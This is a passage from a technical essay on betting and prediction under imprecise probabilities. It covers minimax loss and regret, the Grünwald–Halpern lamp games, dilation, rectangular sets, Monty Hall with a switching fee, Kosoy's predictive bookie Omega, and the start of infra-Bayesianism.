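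Elga argued that this makes imprecise probabilities irrational. Others replied that some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. The interval predictor's choice depends on whether she can count on the second offer. If the bookie commits to both in advance, she accepts the package under minimax loss, since its worst case is a gain of 5. If she has heard only the first offer, she has good reason to refuse. A bookie who knew that θ was 0.7 could buy 25 tickets at 0.6, expect to win 2.5, and never make the second offer.

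### When θ lies outside the interval

Suppose the mint's guarantee is false and θ is actually 0.2. The informed bookie can sell tickets at just under 0.3 to the interval predictor, who loses nearly 0.10 on each. In general, she loses the distance from θ to the nearer end of her interval. The posterior bettor with m = 0.5 loses 0.30 per ticket, so even with a wrong interval, the interval predictor loses only about a third as much. Against uniform neutral prices, the mistake costs her nothing in this example, because her limits are symmetric around 0.5 and she earns 0.21 whatever θ is.

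Usually nobody guarantees the predictor an interval, so she has to estimate one from past tosses. Suppose she watches 100 tosses of a fair coin and uses the standard 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors, or a little under 0.10, on either side of the observed fraction of heads. About one record in 18 gives an interval that excludes 0.5. The informed bookie can then profit, but the interval usually misses by only a little. Averaged over all records, she loses about 0.001 per offer to this bookie, compared with 0.039 for a posterior bettor with a uniform prior. Against uniform neutral prices, she gives up about 0.01 per offer. At these rates, the posterior bettor does better than she does only if fewer than about one offer in five is hostile.

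### Minimax regret when she must take a side

Sometimes the predictor can't abstain. Suppose the bookie names a price r, she has to either buy or sell one ticket at that price, and she knows nothing about θ. Under minimax loss, she should toss a fair coin of her own to decide. Her gains from buying and selling are θ − r and r − θ, so the average is 0 for every θ, and no other choice guarantees as much. But she then ignores the price, although a ticket at 0.05 looks like a much better purchase than one at 0.95, even to someone who knows nothing about θ.

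Minimax regret does respond to the price. If she buys and θ is below r, she should have sold, and her regret is 2(r − θ). The worst case is θ = 0, with a regret of 2r. If she sells, the worst case is θ = 1, with a regret of 2(1 − r). If she buys with probability q, her worst expected regret is the larger of 2rq and 2(1 − r)(1 − q). Raising q increases one and reduces the other, so she does best where they are equal, at

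q = 1 − r, with a worst regret of 2r(1 − r).

At a price of 0.1, she buys 90% of the time and her worst regret is 0.18.

A posterior bettor with m = 0.5 also buys at 0.1, and her worst regret is 0.2, so the two rules nearly agree at extreme prices. They differ most near the middle. At r = 0.49 the posterior bettor buys for certain, because the price is below m, and if the coin never lands heads her regret is 0.98. The minimax regret rule buys 51% of the time, with a worst regret of just under 0.5. Selling for certain has a worst regret of 1.02, so a bettor who doesn't randomize at this price can't get her worst regret below 0.98.

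The randomizing predictor gains (1 − 2r)(θ − r) on average from an offer at price r. If neutral prices are uniform, it averages 1/6 per offer for every θ, compared with 1/4 for the posterior bettor who always uses 0.5. An informed bookie who knows the predictor's rule, but not the outcome of its random draw, does best to set r = (1 + 2θ)/4, which makes the predictor lose (θ − 1/2)²/2 on average. For θ = 0.7, the bookie's best price is 0.6 and the predictor loses 0.02, a tenth of what the posterior bettor loses. The posterior bettor does better on this coin only if fewer than about 32% of the offers are hostile.

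### Soares's objection

Nate Soares argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that the maxmin rule doesn't provide the caution that attracts people to it. He illustrates this with the Game of Drawers. An agent faces one of two boxes, doesn't know which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 (average $3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 (average $5) | Gain $10 |

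If the set of distributions includes certainty of either box, drawer A's worst-case average is 3 dollars and drawer B's is 2. An agent following the maxmin rule therefore picks drawer A and loses 1,000 dollars 99% of the time. A Bayesian who values money linearly would choose drawer A only if she gave Box 1 a probability above 5/6. Soares concludes that an agent following the rule divides uncertainty into two classes, is too defensive about one, and gambles on the other as recklessly as any Bayesian.

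Soares's own essay gives part of the answer, which is that dollars are not utility and an agent should express caution about large losses through her utilities. The reckless gamble comes from treating dollars as utility, and a Bayesian with linear utility who was certain of facing Box 1 would also open drawer A. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule has a utility function too, separate from the set of distributions. In both boxes, an agent with 10,000 dollars and logarithmic utility would rank drawer A below doing nothing, so the maxmin rule would pick drawer B.

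Even after this correction, the rule with linear utility gives up an average of 5 dollars in Box 2 to gain 1 dollar in Box 1. Minimax regret avoids this by choosing drawer B, whose worst regret is 1, over drawer A, whose worst regret is 5.

Soares also describes a tennis match that is already over. The agent thinks her probability that Anabel won ought to be either 0 or 1, but she doesn't know which. Soares says that under the maxmin rule she would refuse a bet at a billion to one on whichever player she liked. That is true if she has to name a player, but if she picks one by tossing a fair coin, she wins with probability 1/2 under every distribution in her set, so she would accept the bet. The uncertainty aversion axiom describes this kind of hedging.

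In the coin game, it makes sense for the predictor to guard against the worst θ while accepting ordinary risk on the toss, because the informed bookie knows θ and can select her offers by it, but she can't see the next toss. So the deeper complaint, that the rule treats an arbitrary part of the agent's uncertainty as hostile, doesn't apply there. A commenter on the essay suggests a similar distinction between bets whose outcome is independent of the side on offer and bets whose outcome isn't.

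Soares accepts that an agent should be defensive against an adversary, and says that a Bayesian would be. The objection to the maxmin agent is that she stays defensive forever, however favourable her circumstances. This is correct, and in the example above it costs her 0.04 on every neutral offer. But a Bayesian has to notice the adversary in time, and the strategic Bayesian failed to do so against a bookie who began with 20 neutral offers. The maxmin rule is a poor general theory of caution, but a reasonable way to bet when the predictor knows what the bookie can exploit and can't put a trustworthy probability on the bookie's behaviour.

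### Learning from data of unknown quality

The interval predictor needs to know how informative her data are before she can turn them into limits. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) study a learner who doesn't know this. The world is in one of two equally likely states, 0 or 1. The learner sees n signals, each of which points to the true state with the same probability p, called the precision. She knows only that p is between 1/2, where the signals are pure noise, and 1, where they are always right. Before seeing the data, she chooses a rule that assigns a probability of state 1 to every possible sample.

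Che and colleagues compare her with an "Oracle" who sees the same signals, knows p and applies Bayes's rule. In the main case, her regret is the squared difference between her probability and the Oracle's, averaged over samples. This is also how much less she would earn than the Oracle if both traded tickets on the state at uniformly random prices. She picks the rule whose worst-case regret over all values of p is smallest.

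The learner minimizes worst-case regret because minimizing worst-case loss would make the problem trivial. The worst case for loss is always pure noise, so she would ignore her data, much as the interval predictor with limits 0 and 1 ignores every offer.

If the learner sees one signal and it points to state 1, the Oracle's probability is p. If she answers a, her regret is (p − a)², which is largest at p = 1/2 or p = 1. The best a is halfway between these values, so she answers 3/4 after a signal for state 1 and 1/4 after a signal for state 0. Her worst regret is then 1/16. The strategic Bayesian who thought there was an even chance that the bookie had peeked set the same prices.

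For larger samples, Che and colleagues treat the problem as a game against an opponent, Nature, who randomizes the signals' precision to maximize the learner's regret. With two signals, Nature chooses pure noise with probability 0.586 and perfect signals otherwise, and the learner gives state 1 a probability of 0.79 after seeing two signals for it. With three or more signals, perfect signals no longer work well for Nature because the learner would recognize them when they all agreed, so Nature mixes pure noise with signals that are only somewhat informative.

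As n grows, the precision of the informative signals approaches 1/2 + 0.8/√n, and Nature uses them a little under half the time. The precision is about 0.58 for 100 signals and 0.508 for 10,000. In both cases, the expected count of correct signals is about 1.6 standard deviations above what pure noise would give, so a larger sample is no easier to tell apart from noise. If the precision fell more slowly, the learner could distinguish the signals from noise and work out the state. If it fell faster, even the Oracle would learn almost nothing, and the learner would have little to regret. The learner's worst-case regret therefore stays above zero however much data she has. Che and colleagues prove that the 1/√n rate holds for any finite set of signals and for a wide class of scoring rules, not just squared error.

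This Nature chooses the precision knowing the sample size, but most real sources have a fixed quality. If that quality is at all better than noise, the same learner eventually finds the truth, but slowly. In large samples, the Oracle's squared error shrinks at least exponentially in n, while the learner's shrinks exponentially in √n. To cut an error from 1% to 0.01%, the Oracle needs about twice as much data, and the learner needs about four times as much. Che and colleagues call this the price of robustness. In large samples, the learner almost always treats the evidence as weaker than it is, but in small ones she can treat it as stronger, as when she answers 0.75 after one signal with a precision of 0.6.

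The model assumes that signals are never worse than noise, which is false if the bookie sometimes makes offers to mislead. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the learner's best answer after one signal would be 1/2, with a worst-case regret of 1/4, and she would again be ignoring her data.

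## Why it matters what the bookie knows when choosing

So far, the interval predictor has faced each offer with fixed limits. Often she also sees something just before she acts, and has to decide whether to change her limits in response. If she follows the minimax loss rule, whether she should change them depends on whether the bookie also sees it before choosing.

### One lamp, two games

Take a coin-tossing machine like the earlier one, with a lamp that is red or green on each toss. The coin lands heads on two thirds of all tosses. The predictor knows this, but she doesn't know how often each colour appears or how the lamp relates to the coin. Her set of possible distributions therefore contains every joint distribution of lamp and coin in which heads has a probability of 2/3. On each toss she sees the lamp and must then predict heads or tails. She loses 1 if she is wrong and 0 if she is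 right. (This is like having to buy or sell one ticket at 0.5, which gains 0.5 when she is right and loses 0.5 when she is wrong.)

Grünwald and Halpern use these numbers to compare two games. In what we can call the bookie-first game, the moves are:

1. The bookie picks a distribution from the set.
2. The lamp lights according to that distribution, and both players see it.
3. The predictor makes her prediction, at random if she likes.
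4. The coin lands according to the same distribution, given the colour of the lamp.
5. The bookie gains whatever the predictor loses.

In the lamp-first game, the first two moves change places:

1. The lamp lights, by any procedure, and both players see it.
2. The bookie picks a distribution from the set that gives this colour a positive probability.

The other three moves are the same in both games. The bookie doesn't foresee the prediction in either game, but in the lamp-first game she can pick one distribution after red and a different one after green.

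In the bookie-first game, a predictor who always says heads is wrong a third of the time, whatever the bookie picks. No rule can guarantee a lower error rate, because the bookie can pick a distribution in which the lamp is independent of the coin. The minimax rule is therefore to ignore the lamp and predict heads.

Now suppose the lamp is red in the lamp-first game. The probability of heads given red, q, can be anything from 0 to 1. For example, say red appears on a third of tosses. Heads comes up 2/3 of the time overall if red tosses always land tails and green tosses always land heads, but also if red tosses always land heads and green tosses land heads half the time. So she has to take a side knowing nothing about q. As in the earlier case where she couldn't abstain, her minimax choice is to toss a fair coin of her own, which makes her wrong half the time. The same holds after green.

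The minimax predictor is wrong 1/3 of the time in one game and 1/2 of the time in the other. The gap widens for a more lopsided coin. If heads has a probability of 0.99, a predictor that ignores the lamp is wrong 1% of the time, while the other rule is still wrong half the time.

In the lamp-first game, the overall frequency of heads does not have to be 2/3. After red, the bookie can pick a distribution in which red never occurs with heads, and after green, one in which green never occurs with heads. The coin would then never land heads, even though each distribution gives heads an overall probability of 2/3. So a predictor who knows that two thirds of the tosses she bets on will land heads is not playing the lamp-first game.

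### Minimax as an equilibrium and as a Bayes rule

Grünwald and Halpern prove that both games have a Nash equilibrium and that the predictor's equilibrium strategy is always a minimax rule. Let V be her expected loss in equilibrium. V is the worst case for her rule, because the bookie cannot raise her loss by changing strategy. Every other rule loses at least V against the bookie's equilibrium strategy, since otherwise she could do better by switching, so no rule has a better worst case and hers is minimax. An equilibrium exists by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, given that the numbers of observations, outcomes and actions are finite and the players may randomize.

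The same argument connects minimax to Bayesian prediction. If the bookie picks at random among several distributions, their average is itself a distribution, and the predictor's equilibrium rule minimizes expected loss under it. A Bayesian whose prior is that average could follow the same rule. The prior is worst-case because the best rule for any other distribution the bookie could produce would have no greater expected loss.

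In the bookie-first game, the worst-case prior makes the lamp independent of the coin. Conditioning this prior on red leaves the probability of heads at 2/3, so the minimax predictor acts just like a Bayesian who is certain that the lamp is irrelevant. In general, ignoring the observation is minimax in this game if the bookie can always make it useless without changing the overall probabilities. *When Ignorance is Bliss* gives the example of a doctor who knows how likely flu and tuberculosis are and then learns the patient's address. The address may be linked to the disease, but the doctor doesn't know how. Many doctors would leave it out of the decision, which is right by the minimax standard.

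In the lamp-first game, the worst-case prior gives heads a probability of 1/2 after either colour. Every prediction is equally good under that prior, so Bayesian reasoning doesn't determine which one to make. Only flipping a coin is safe whatever q the bookie picks. A Bayesian who broke the tie by always saying heads would be wrong every time if the bookie picked q = 0.

### Dilation

In the lamp example, the predictor starts with an exact probability of 2/3, but after she sees the lamp, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians call it dilation when an observation widens the range of possible probabilities whatever its result.

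Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, take a simple example from Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way at all. The two results might always match, or always differ. Let c be the unknown probability that they match. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is

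½c + ½(1 − c) = ½,

because c cancels out. After the first toss lands heads, the probability is c, and after tails it is 1 − c. Either way it could be anything from 0 to 1.

The widening is reasonable, since she now needs to know c and knows nothing about it. But it affects her bets oddly. If the bookie offers a ticket on the second toss for 0.4, an interval predictor who hasn't seen the first toss buys it and gains 0.1 on average. Once she has seen the first toss, her limits are 0 and 1, so she declines the ticket whichever way the toss landed.

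### Would she pay not to look?

A predictor who plans before the lamp lights, using the minimax rule, will decide to say heads whatever the colour. If she then conditions every distribution in her set on the colour she sees and applies the rule again, she will toss a coin instead. She knows beforehand that she will abandon her plan. This is called time inconsistency. It cannot happen to a Bayesian with a single prior, because the best plan under one prior contains the best action for each colour.

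The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out that a predictor who is going to condition on the lamp would pay to avoid seeing it, an awkward consequence that *When Ignorance is Bliss* discusses. Her worst-case error rate is 1/3 without the lamp and 1/2 with it, so she should pay up to 1/6 per toss to stay ignorant. (Good's theorem rules this out when she has a single prior and the bookie is neutral.) Seidenfeld took her willingness to pay as evidence against conditioning first and applying minimax afterwards, and as a problem for minimax reasoning in general. The statistician Thomas Augustin, who had noticed the same discrepancy, thought that "there are sound arguments for both" ways of applying the rule.

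Grünwald and Halpern answer that there is no real inconsistency, because the two recommendations belong to different games. In the bookie-first game, the predictor should say heads, both when she plans and after she sees the lamp. In the lamp-first game, she should toss a coin at both times. She contradicts herself only if she plans for one game and then plays the other. Information can harm her in the lamp-first game because the bookie also learns the colour and may get more use out of it. The economists Emre Ozdenoren and James Peck independently gave the same kind of explanation for puzzles based on Ellsberg's urns.

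What the bookie knows also determines whether it makes sense for the predictor to pay to avoid seeing the lamp. In the bookie-first game she has no need to pay, since she can look at the lamp and ignore it. In the lamp-first game, paying makes sense only if it hides the lamp from the bookie too. If the predictor always said heads without looking, a bookie who could see the lamp could pick, after each colour, a distribution in which that colour never occurs with heads.

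In the bookie-first game, the answer requires the predictor to stick to her plan after seeing the lamp. Suppose red always goes with tails and green always goes with heads. A predictor who always says heads is wrong on every red toss and right on every green one. Her guarantee of 1/3 is an average over both colours, and when the lamp is red, the green tosses can't improve that prediction. Someone who judges each choice on its own may find the average an unconvincing reason to say heads. But a predictor who faces many tosses at equal stakes will also see green ones, and the plan guarantees her a smaller total loss.

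### Rectangular sets

The two games sometimes have the same answer. For example, suppose the bookie owns two machines. Machine A lights red on 90% of tosses and machine B lights green on 90%. On both machines, the coin lands heads 90% of the time when the lamp shows its usual colour and 10% of the time when it shows the other one. (The example is Grünwald and Halpern's, with a number filled in.) On either machine, the coin lands heads on 82% of tosses overall.

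In the bookie-first game, the bookie has to pick a machine before the lamp lights. If the lamp is red, the machine is probably A, and heads is likely. A predictor who always says heads is wrong only 18% of the time on either machine. In the lamp-first game, the bookie can wait for the red light and then pick machine B, on which red tosses rarely land heads. The predictor can no longer infer anything about the machine, so she guesses at random and is wrong half the time.

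The bookie gains because she can now combine one machine's lamp with the other's coin. A set of distributions is rectangular if it already contains every such combination. That is, if you take the frequency of the colours from one member of the set and the probability of heads given each colour from any member, perhaps a different one for each colour, the resulting distribution is also in the set. The two machines don't form a rectangular set, because neither machine both usually lights red and usually lands tails when it does. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider stated the condition in its general form in 2003.

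The following set passes. The lamp is red half the time and green otherwise. The probability of heads is between 0.2 and 0.4 on red tosses and between 0.6 and 0.9 on green ones, and the value for one color doesn't restrict the value for the other. A predictor who conditions on the lamp says tails on red and heads on green, and is wrong at most 40% of the time. No plan can guarantee a lower error rate, because the bookie can choose 0.4 and 0.6 together from the start. A predictor who ignores the lamp can't guarantee an error rate below 50%.

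Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, any rule that is minimax after conditioning is also minimax as a plan, for every loss function that depends only on the prediction and the outcome. If every distribution in the set also gives each observation a positive probability, the converse holds too, and time inconsistency disappears. This is because the worst-case loss for a plan is then the sum of the worst-case losses for red and green, weighted by how often the colours appear. Both the best plan and conditioning make each of these losses as small as possible.

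The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and the lamp is red half the time in both cases. This set is not rectangular, yet a predictor who conditions and then applies minimax still gets a minimax plan.

Rectangularity also helps with calibration. Calibration requires each range a predictor announces to match what could be true over all the occasions on which she announces it. Conditioning fails this test in the original lamp example, because the predictor announces "anything from 0 to 1" on every toss, whatever the colour, although the probability of heads over all tosses is exactly 2/3. If the set is rectangular and also contains every mixture of its members, conditioning is calibrated, and no calibrated rule gives narrower ranges.

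A predictor could make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but this can discard information. For the machine that lands heads two thirds of the time, she would have to add every possible distribution of lamp and coin, and so give up the only thing she knows, which is the probability of heads. She would then be consistent because she would always act as if she were in the lamp-first game.

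### Stakes that depend on the lamp

A guarantee that averages over red and green tosses is safe only if both colours have the same stakes. *When Ignorance is Bliss* analyses the case where the stakes differ.

Suppose first that losses double on green tosses. Always saying heads is still the predictor's minimax plan for the machine that lands heads two thirds of the time, because the bookie could make the lamp green on every toss, which would give her no information. But she no longer knows her average loss in advance. It is 1/3 if the lamp is red whenever the machine lands tails, and 2/3 if it is green whenever the machine lands tails.

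Suppose instead that losses double when the lamp and the coin disagree, meaning red with heads or green with tails. With a fair coin, always saying heads now loses an average of 1 if every tail comes with green. The predictor does better to follow the lamp with probability 1/3, saying heads on green and tails on red, and to go against it with probability 2/3. She then loses 2 with probability 1/3 when the lamp and coin disagree, and 1 with probability 2/3 when they agree. Her expected loss is therefore 2/3 whatever the bookie chooses. Ignoring the lamp is no longer optimal, and conditioning on it leads to the same rule, so the plan matches the later choice. The same is true for any coin whose overall probability of heads lies strictly between 1/3 and 2/3.

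The paper's closing discussion connects this to what the bookie knows, since the stakes can depend on an observation only if the bookie knows it when setting them.

On the earlier machine, where heads had a probability of 0.3 after red and 0.9 after green, a predictor who ignored the lamp and bought one ticket at 0.5 on every toss gained 0.1 per toss on average. A bookie who understands the lamp can turn this gain into a loss without refusing any sale. If she sells three tickets on every red toss and one on every green toss, the predictor loses 0.1 per toss on average.

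Against this bookie, the predictor should condition on the lamp's colour. She knows only that heads has an overall probability of 0.6, so after she sees either colour, her limits on the probability of heads become 0 and 1, and she declines every bet priced in between. That seemed wasteful when the stakes were equal, but here it is the only safe choice because the bookie can put all the money on whichever colour is bad for her.

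### Ignoring the lamp or learning from it

A Bayesian can instead learn from past tosses how the lamp relates to the coin. *When Ignorance is Bliss* compares her with an agent who ignores the lamp.

Both agents know that the coin is fair overall. The Bayesian starts with independent uniform priors for the probability of green given heads and the probability of green given tails. She watches four tosses with their lamp colours, sees the lamp for the fifth, and predicts how the coin will land. The loss is 1.4 for wrongly saying heads and 1 for wrongly saying tails. The agent who ignores the lamp always says tails, for an average loss of 0.5. The Bayesian says heads when her odds of heads to tails are above 1.4, or a probability of about 0.58.

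If there were h heads and t tails among the four tosses, with green on a of the heads and b of the tails, and the lamp is now green, her odds of heads are

(a + 1)/(b + 1) × (t + 2)/(h + 2).

If the lamp is red, the same formula applies with the counts for red. Suppose she saw two heads, both with green, and two tails, both with red. A green lamp then gives odds of 3 to 1 on heads, so she says heads. If the lamp is actually irrelevant, this record was a coincidence, and her average loss from saying heads is 0.7 instead of 0.5.

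The paper reports that when the lamp is irrelevant and both colours are equally common, the Bayesian makes this mistake with probability about 0.35, which raises her average loss by about 14%. Counting the cases gives a smaller figure. There are 256 equally likely records of four tosses with their lamp colours, and the table shows how many lead her to say heads after a green lamp. The counts for red are the same.

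| Heads in the four tosses | Possible records | Records after which she says heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 5 |
| 1 | 64 | 20 |
| 2 | 96 | 30 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 256 | 72 |

The probability is therefore 72/256, or about 0.28. Each mistake adds 0.2 to her loss on average, so her loss rises by 0.056, or about 11%. The printed figures are too high, but the qualitative point holds, and the agent who ignores the lamp does better in this case.

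Before she has seen any tosses, the Bayesian also ignores the lamp, because her prior treats the two colours alike. One toss changes this. If it was green and landed heads, her probability of heads on the next green toss rises from 0.5 to 0.57. A uniform prior gives zero probability to the lamp being exactly irrelevant, so she treats every coincidence between colour and outcome as informative. Other standard "uninformative" priors, including Jeffreys's, also give irrelevance zero probability. Grünwald and Halpern suggest that she could give it a prior probability of one half, which would help her recognize it. Even with the uniform prior, she makes the mistake less often as the record grows.

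If the lamp determines the coin, so that green always means heads and red always means tails, the Bayesian predicts correctly after every possible record of four tosses. Even if all four were red and landed tails, the Bayesian gives odds of 3 to 1 for heads when the lamp is green. The other agent still loses 0.5 on average, so the Bayesian is ahead by 0.5.

Learning from the lamp therefore raises the predictor's loss by 0.056 in one case and lowers it by 0.5 in the other. If these were the only two possibilities, she should ignore the lamp only if she were at least about 90% sure that it was irrelevant. Ignoring it is still the better choice under minimax loss, because its worst-case loss is 0.5 rather than 0.556. The Bayesian does better under minimax regret, at least between these two cases, though Grünwald and Halpern did not know whether some other distribution would be worse for her.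 A bookie who chose the machine would never supply one whose lamp revealed the result. But if nobody chose it with the predictor in mind, the possible gain of 0.5 is a strong reason to learn from the lamp.

### Monty Hall with a fee for switching

In the Monty Hall problem, ignoring the observation and conditioning the whole set on it can both be the wrong plan. A contestant picks one of three doors, say door 1. A car is equally likely to be behind each door, and the other two doors hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the other closed door.

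The unknown is how the host chooses between doors 2 and 3 when the car is behind door 1. If he always opens door 3 in that case, then once he opens it, the car is equally likely to be behind doors 1 and 2. If he never does, opening door 3 proves that the car is behind door 2. So once door 3 is open, the probability that the contestant's first choice, door 1, was right can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The same range applies if the host opens door 2 instead.

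A contestant who always switches wins unless the car is behind door 1, so she loses a third of the time whatever the host's habits. This is the minimax plan. It is also one of several choices that are minimax after conditioning, so the two approaches don't conflict yet. Grünwald and Halpern separate them by adding a small fee for switching. In their formula the contestant pays the fee only if the switch fails. If she pays it every time, and losing the car counts as a loss of 1, a fee of 0.03 gives these results:

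| Rule | What the contestant does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax plan | Always switches | 0.363 |
| Conditioning, then minimax | Switches with probability 1/2 | 0.515 |
| Ignoring the opened door | Never switches | 0.667 |

(With their version of the fee, the conditioning rule switches with a probability slightly below 1/2.)

If the contestant ignores which door was opened, every door stays at 1/3, so she has no reason to pay the fee. Conditioning goes wrong for the same reason as it did with the lamp. Whether door 2 or door 3 opens, she guards against a host who always opens that door when he can. No host can have both habits, so her set is not rectangular, and conditioning protects her against a combination that the set excludes.

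The minimax plan is still the Bayes rule for a worst-case prior, under which the host opens either door with equal probability when he has a choice. The contestant's first door then keeps its probability of 1/3 and the other closed door gets 2/3, the usual textbook answer. *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, a thesis by van Ommen (2015), recommends such worst-case strategies as priors for a Bayesian who doesn't know how someone chooses what to tell her.

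In Van Ommen's other example, someone rolls a fair die and says only that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. The only other thing they could have said is that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. The obvious answer of 1/4 for each remaining number can't be right after both statements, because a roll of 3 or 4 fits either one. If the speaker chooses at random when both statements are true, then 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/3, and 3 and 4 each have 1/6. These are also the worst-case optimal probabilities under logarithmic loss, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual result. A predictor who uses them hedges between a speaker who always says {1, 2, 3, 4} after a 3 or a 4 and one who never does.

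However, van Ommen shows that logarithmic loss and squared error can give different worst-case answers in similar games. The worst-case prior then depends on how the predictor will be scored as well as on what she knows, so it is odd to treat that prior as a belief.

The earlier warning about stakes applies here too. Suppose the bookie charges 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if switching would win the car. If she sells one in every show, whichever door the host opens, the ticket pays off two thirds of the time and the buyer gains an average of 0.067. But if she knows that this host opens door 3 whenever he can, she can choose to sell tickets only after he opens door 3. Those tickets pay off half the time, and the buyer loses an average of 0.1.

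## Repeated bets against a bookie who foresees the predictor's choice

In both lamp games, the bookie had to act before she knew what the predictor would say. A fully adversarial bookie also knows the predictor's choice in advance. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy calls such a bookie Omega, and argues that a Bayesian can lose every bet against it, suspect that it is cheating, and still find no reason to stop betting.

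### Kosoy's argument

Suppose Omega has a large supply of fair coins, already tossed and covered, and knows how each one landed. In every round it puts one coin on the table, and the predictor may buy or sell a ticket on it for 1/2. The argument has three premises:

1. A Bayesian can always choose without randomizing. The expected gain from a random choice is an average of the expected gains from the options, so it never exceeds the best of them.
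2. One side of any bet has an expected gain of at least zero. Her expected gains from buying and selling at the same price add up to zero, so they can't both be negative.
3. Omega predicts her choice. If it foresees that she will buy, it puts out a coin showing tails, and if it foresees that she will sell, it puts out one showing heads.

She therefore accepts every bet and loses 1/2 each time, or 50 after 100 rounds. Omega needs only enough coins to find one that she will get wrong, and it never turns a coin over.

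Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a version with two yes-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega picks one to ask, and the bettor can answer yes or no, or refuse to bet. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1. If Omega picked the question blindly, the bettor would gain 5 cents per bet on average. But the bettor is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that the bettor will get wrong. The bettor therefore loses 47.5 cents per bet on average (1.1 × 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.475).

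| Questions Omega can choose from | Average result per bet |
|---|---|
| 1 | +$0.05 |
| 2 | −$0.475 |
| 3 | −$0.7375 |
| 10 | −$0.998 |

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, though it isn't strictly one, since a bettor lucky enough to be right about every question wins. With many questions, the difference hardly matters.

### Suspicion and coin flips

Suppose the predictor treats Omega's coins as tosses of a single coin, starts from the uniform prior, and buys when she is indifferent. Her price is 1/2 at first, so she buys, and the coin shows tails. Her price falls to 1/3, so she sells, and the next coin shows heads. That returns her price to 1/2, and the cycle repeats. She loses every bet, even though half the coins show heads and her price converges to 1/2.

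She may notice that the coins alternate, but if she then expects heads and buys, Omega puts out tails. If she instead decides to do the opposite of whatever looks best, Omega foresees that too. Omega can foresee her choice under any rule that turns her record into a definite choice, because it can run the rule before she does.

A bad model doesn't cost her this much when the bookie lacks foresight. Gelb also describes a sequence with 1 head, then 2 tails, then 4 heads, then 8 tails, and so on. The uniform-prior predictor never learns this pattern. At the end of each long run, she gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up. But she switches to favoring the other side a third of the way through the next run, so at a price of 1/2 she wins two bets in three.

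Against Omega, she can stop the losses by tossing her own coin to decide whether to buy or sell. She then wins half the time whichever coin Omega puts out, so her average gain is zero. After 100 bets her total has a standard deviation of 5, whereas before she was certain to lose 50. This works at any price, as long as she can buy and sell at the same price. If Omega keeps a margin, selling tickets at 0.52 and buying them at 0.48, she loses 0.02 per bet on average by flipping and should refuse to bet.

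The coin has to be private. If Omega guesses her choice correctly with probability a, she loses an average of a − 1/2 per bet, so if Omega can predict the coin 60% of the time, she loses an average of 0.1 per bet.

### Can a Bayesian escape?

Several people have replied that an offer is evidence. Updating on offers helped the strategic Bayesian because an offer to sell suggested tails. Omega lets her take either side, so its offer doesn't favour heads or tails. But she can learn that her own choice will be wrong, which means heads has probability 0 given that she buys and 1 given that she sells. Both sides then have an expected gain of −1/2, so Kosoy's second premise fails and she refuses.

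Evidential decision theory allows her to use those probabilities because it evaluates an act by what it indicates. Causal decision theory doesn't, because the coin on the table has already landed and her choice can't change it. A causal Bayesian can still avoid losing if she commits to a policy before Omega picks the coin, since her policy affects which coin it picks. In Gelb's example, any fixed set of answers loses 47.5 cents per bet, refusing to bet gains nothing, and answering by a private coin flip gains 5 cents.

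Gelb says that the Bayesian must either lose or adopt an odd causal structure. The structure seems fairly ordinary once the bettor knows that Omega chooses the question after predicting the answer, but it is harder to see how the bettor would know this. Kosoy's underlying complaint is the grain-of-truth problem again: Bayesians' priors contain only hypotheses they can compute, and they can't fully simulate an opponent who is simulating them.

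A Bayesian may refuse a bet when she is indifferent to it, but Omega can remove the indifference by paying slightly better than fair odds. By the bettor's own probabilities, refusing Gelb's bet lowers her expected winnings by at least 5 cents.

One commenter pointed out to Kosoy that Bayesians may also randomize. Kosoy accepts that the coin flip is optimal under a prior that makes heads and tails equally likely. But always buying is also optimal under that prior, so, as in the lamp-first game, Bayes-optimality is not a reason to choose the coin flip over buying. If the predictor's probability of heads is 0.51 instead, the coin flip is no longer optimal, because buying looks better by 0.01.

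Kosoy also considers adding a little random noise to the Bayesian's beliefs, so that she chooses at random when her probability is close to the price. This works well only if the noise is large compared with the gap between her probability and the price. With a probability of 0.51 and noise spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, she buys 60% of the time and loses 0.1 per bet on average.

### Infra-Bayesianism

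Kosoy first called the alternative quasi-Bayesianism, then developed it into infra-Bayesianism with a collaborator who writes as Diffractor. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), they explain that a hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions. It can specify one regularity, such as "every other bit is 0", and leave everything else open. The agent uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule to choose a whole course of action.

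The theory also changes how the agent updates, to avoid the time inconsistency of the lamp games. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The environment is either Copy or Reverse Heads. In Copy, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, the agent earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". After tails, the agent should say "tails". The table compares the two plans for what to say after heads.

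| Said after heads | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

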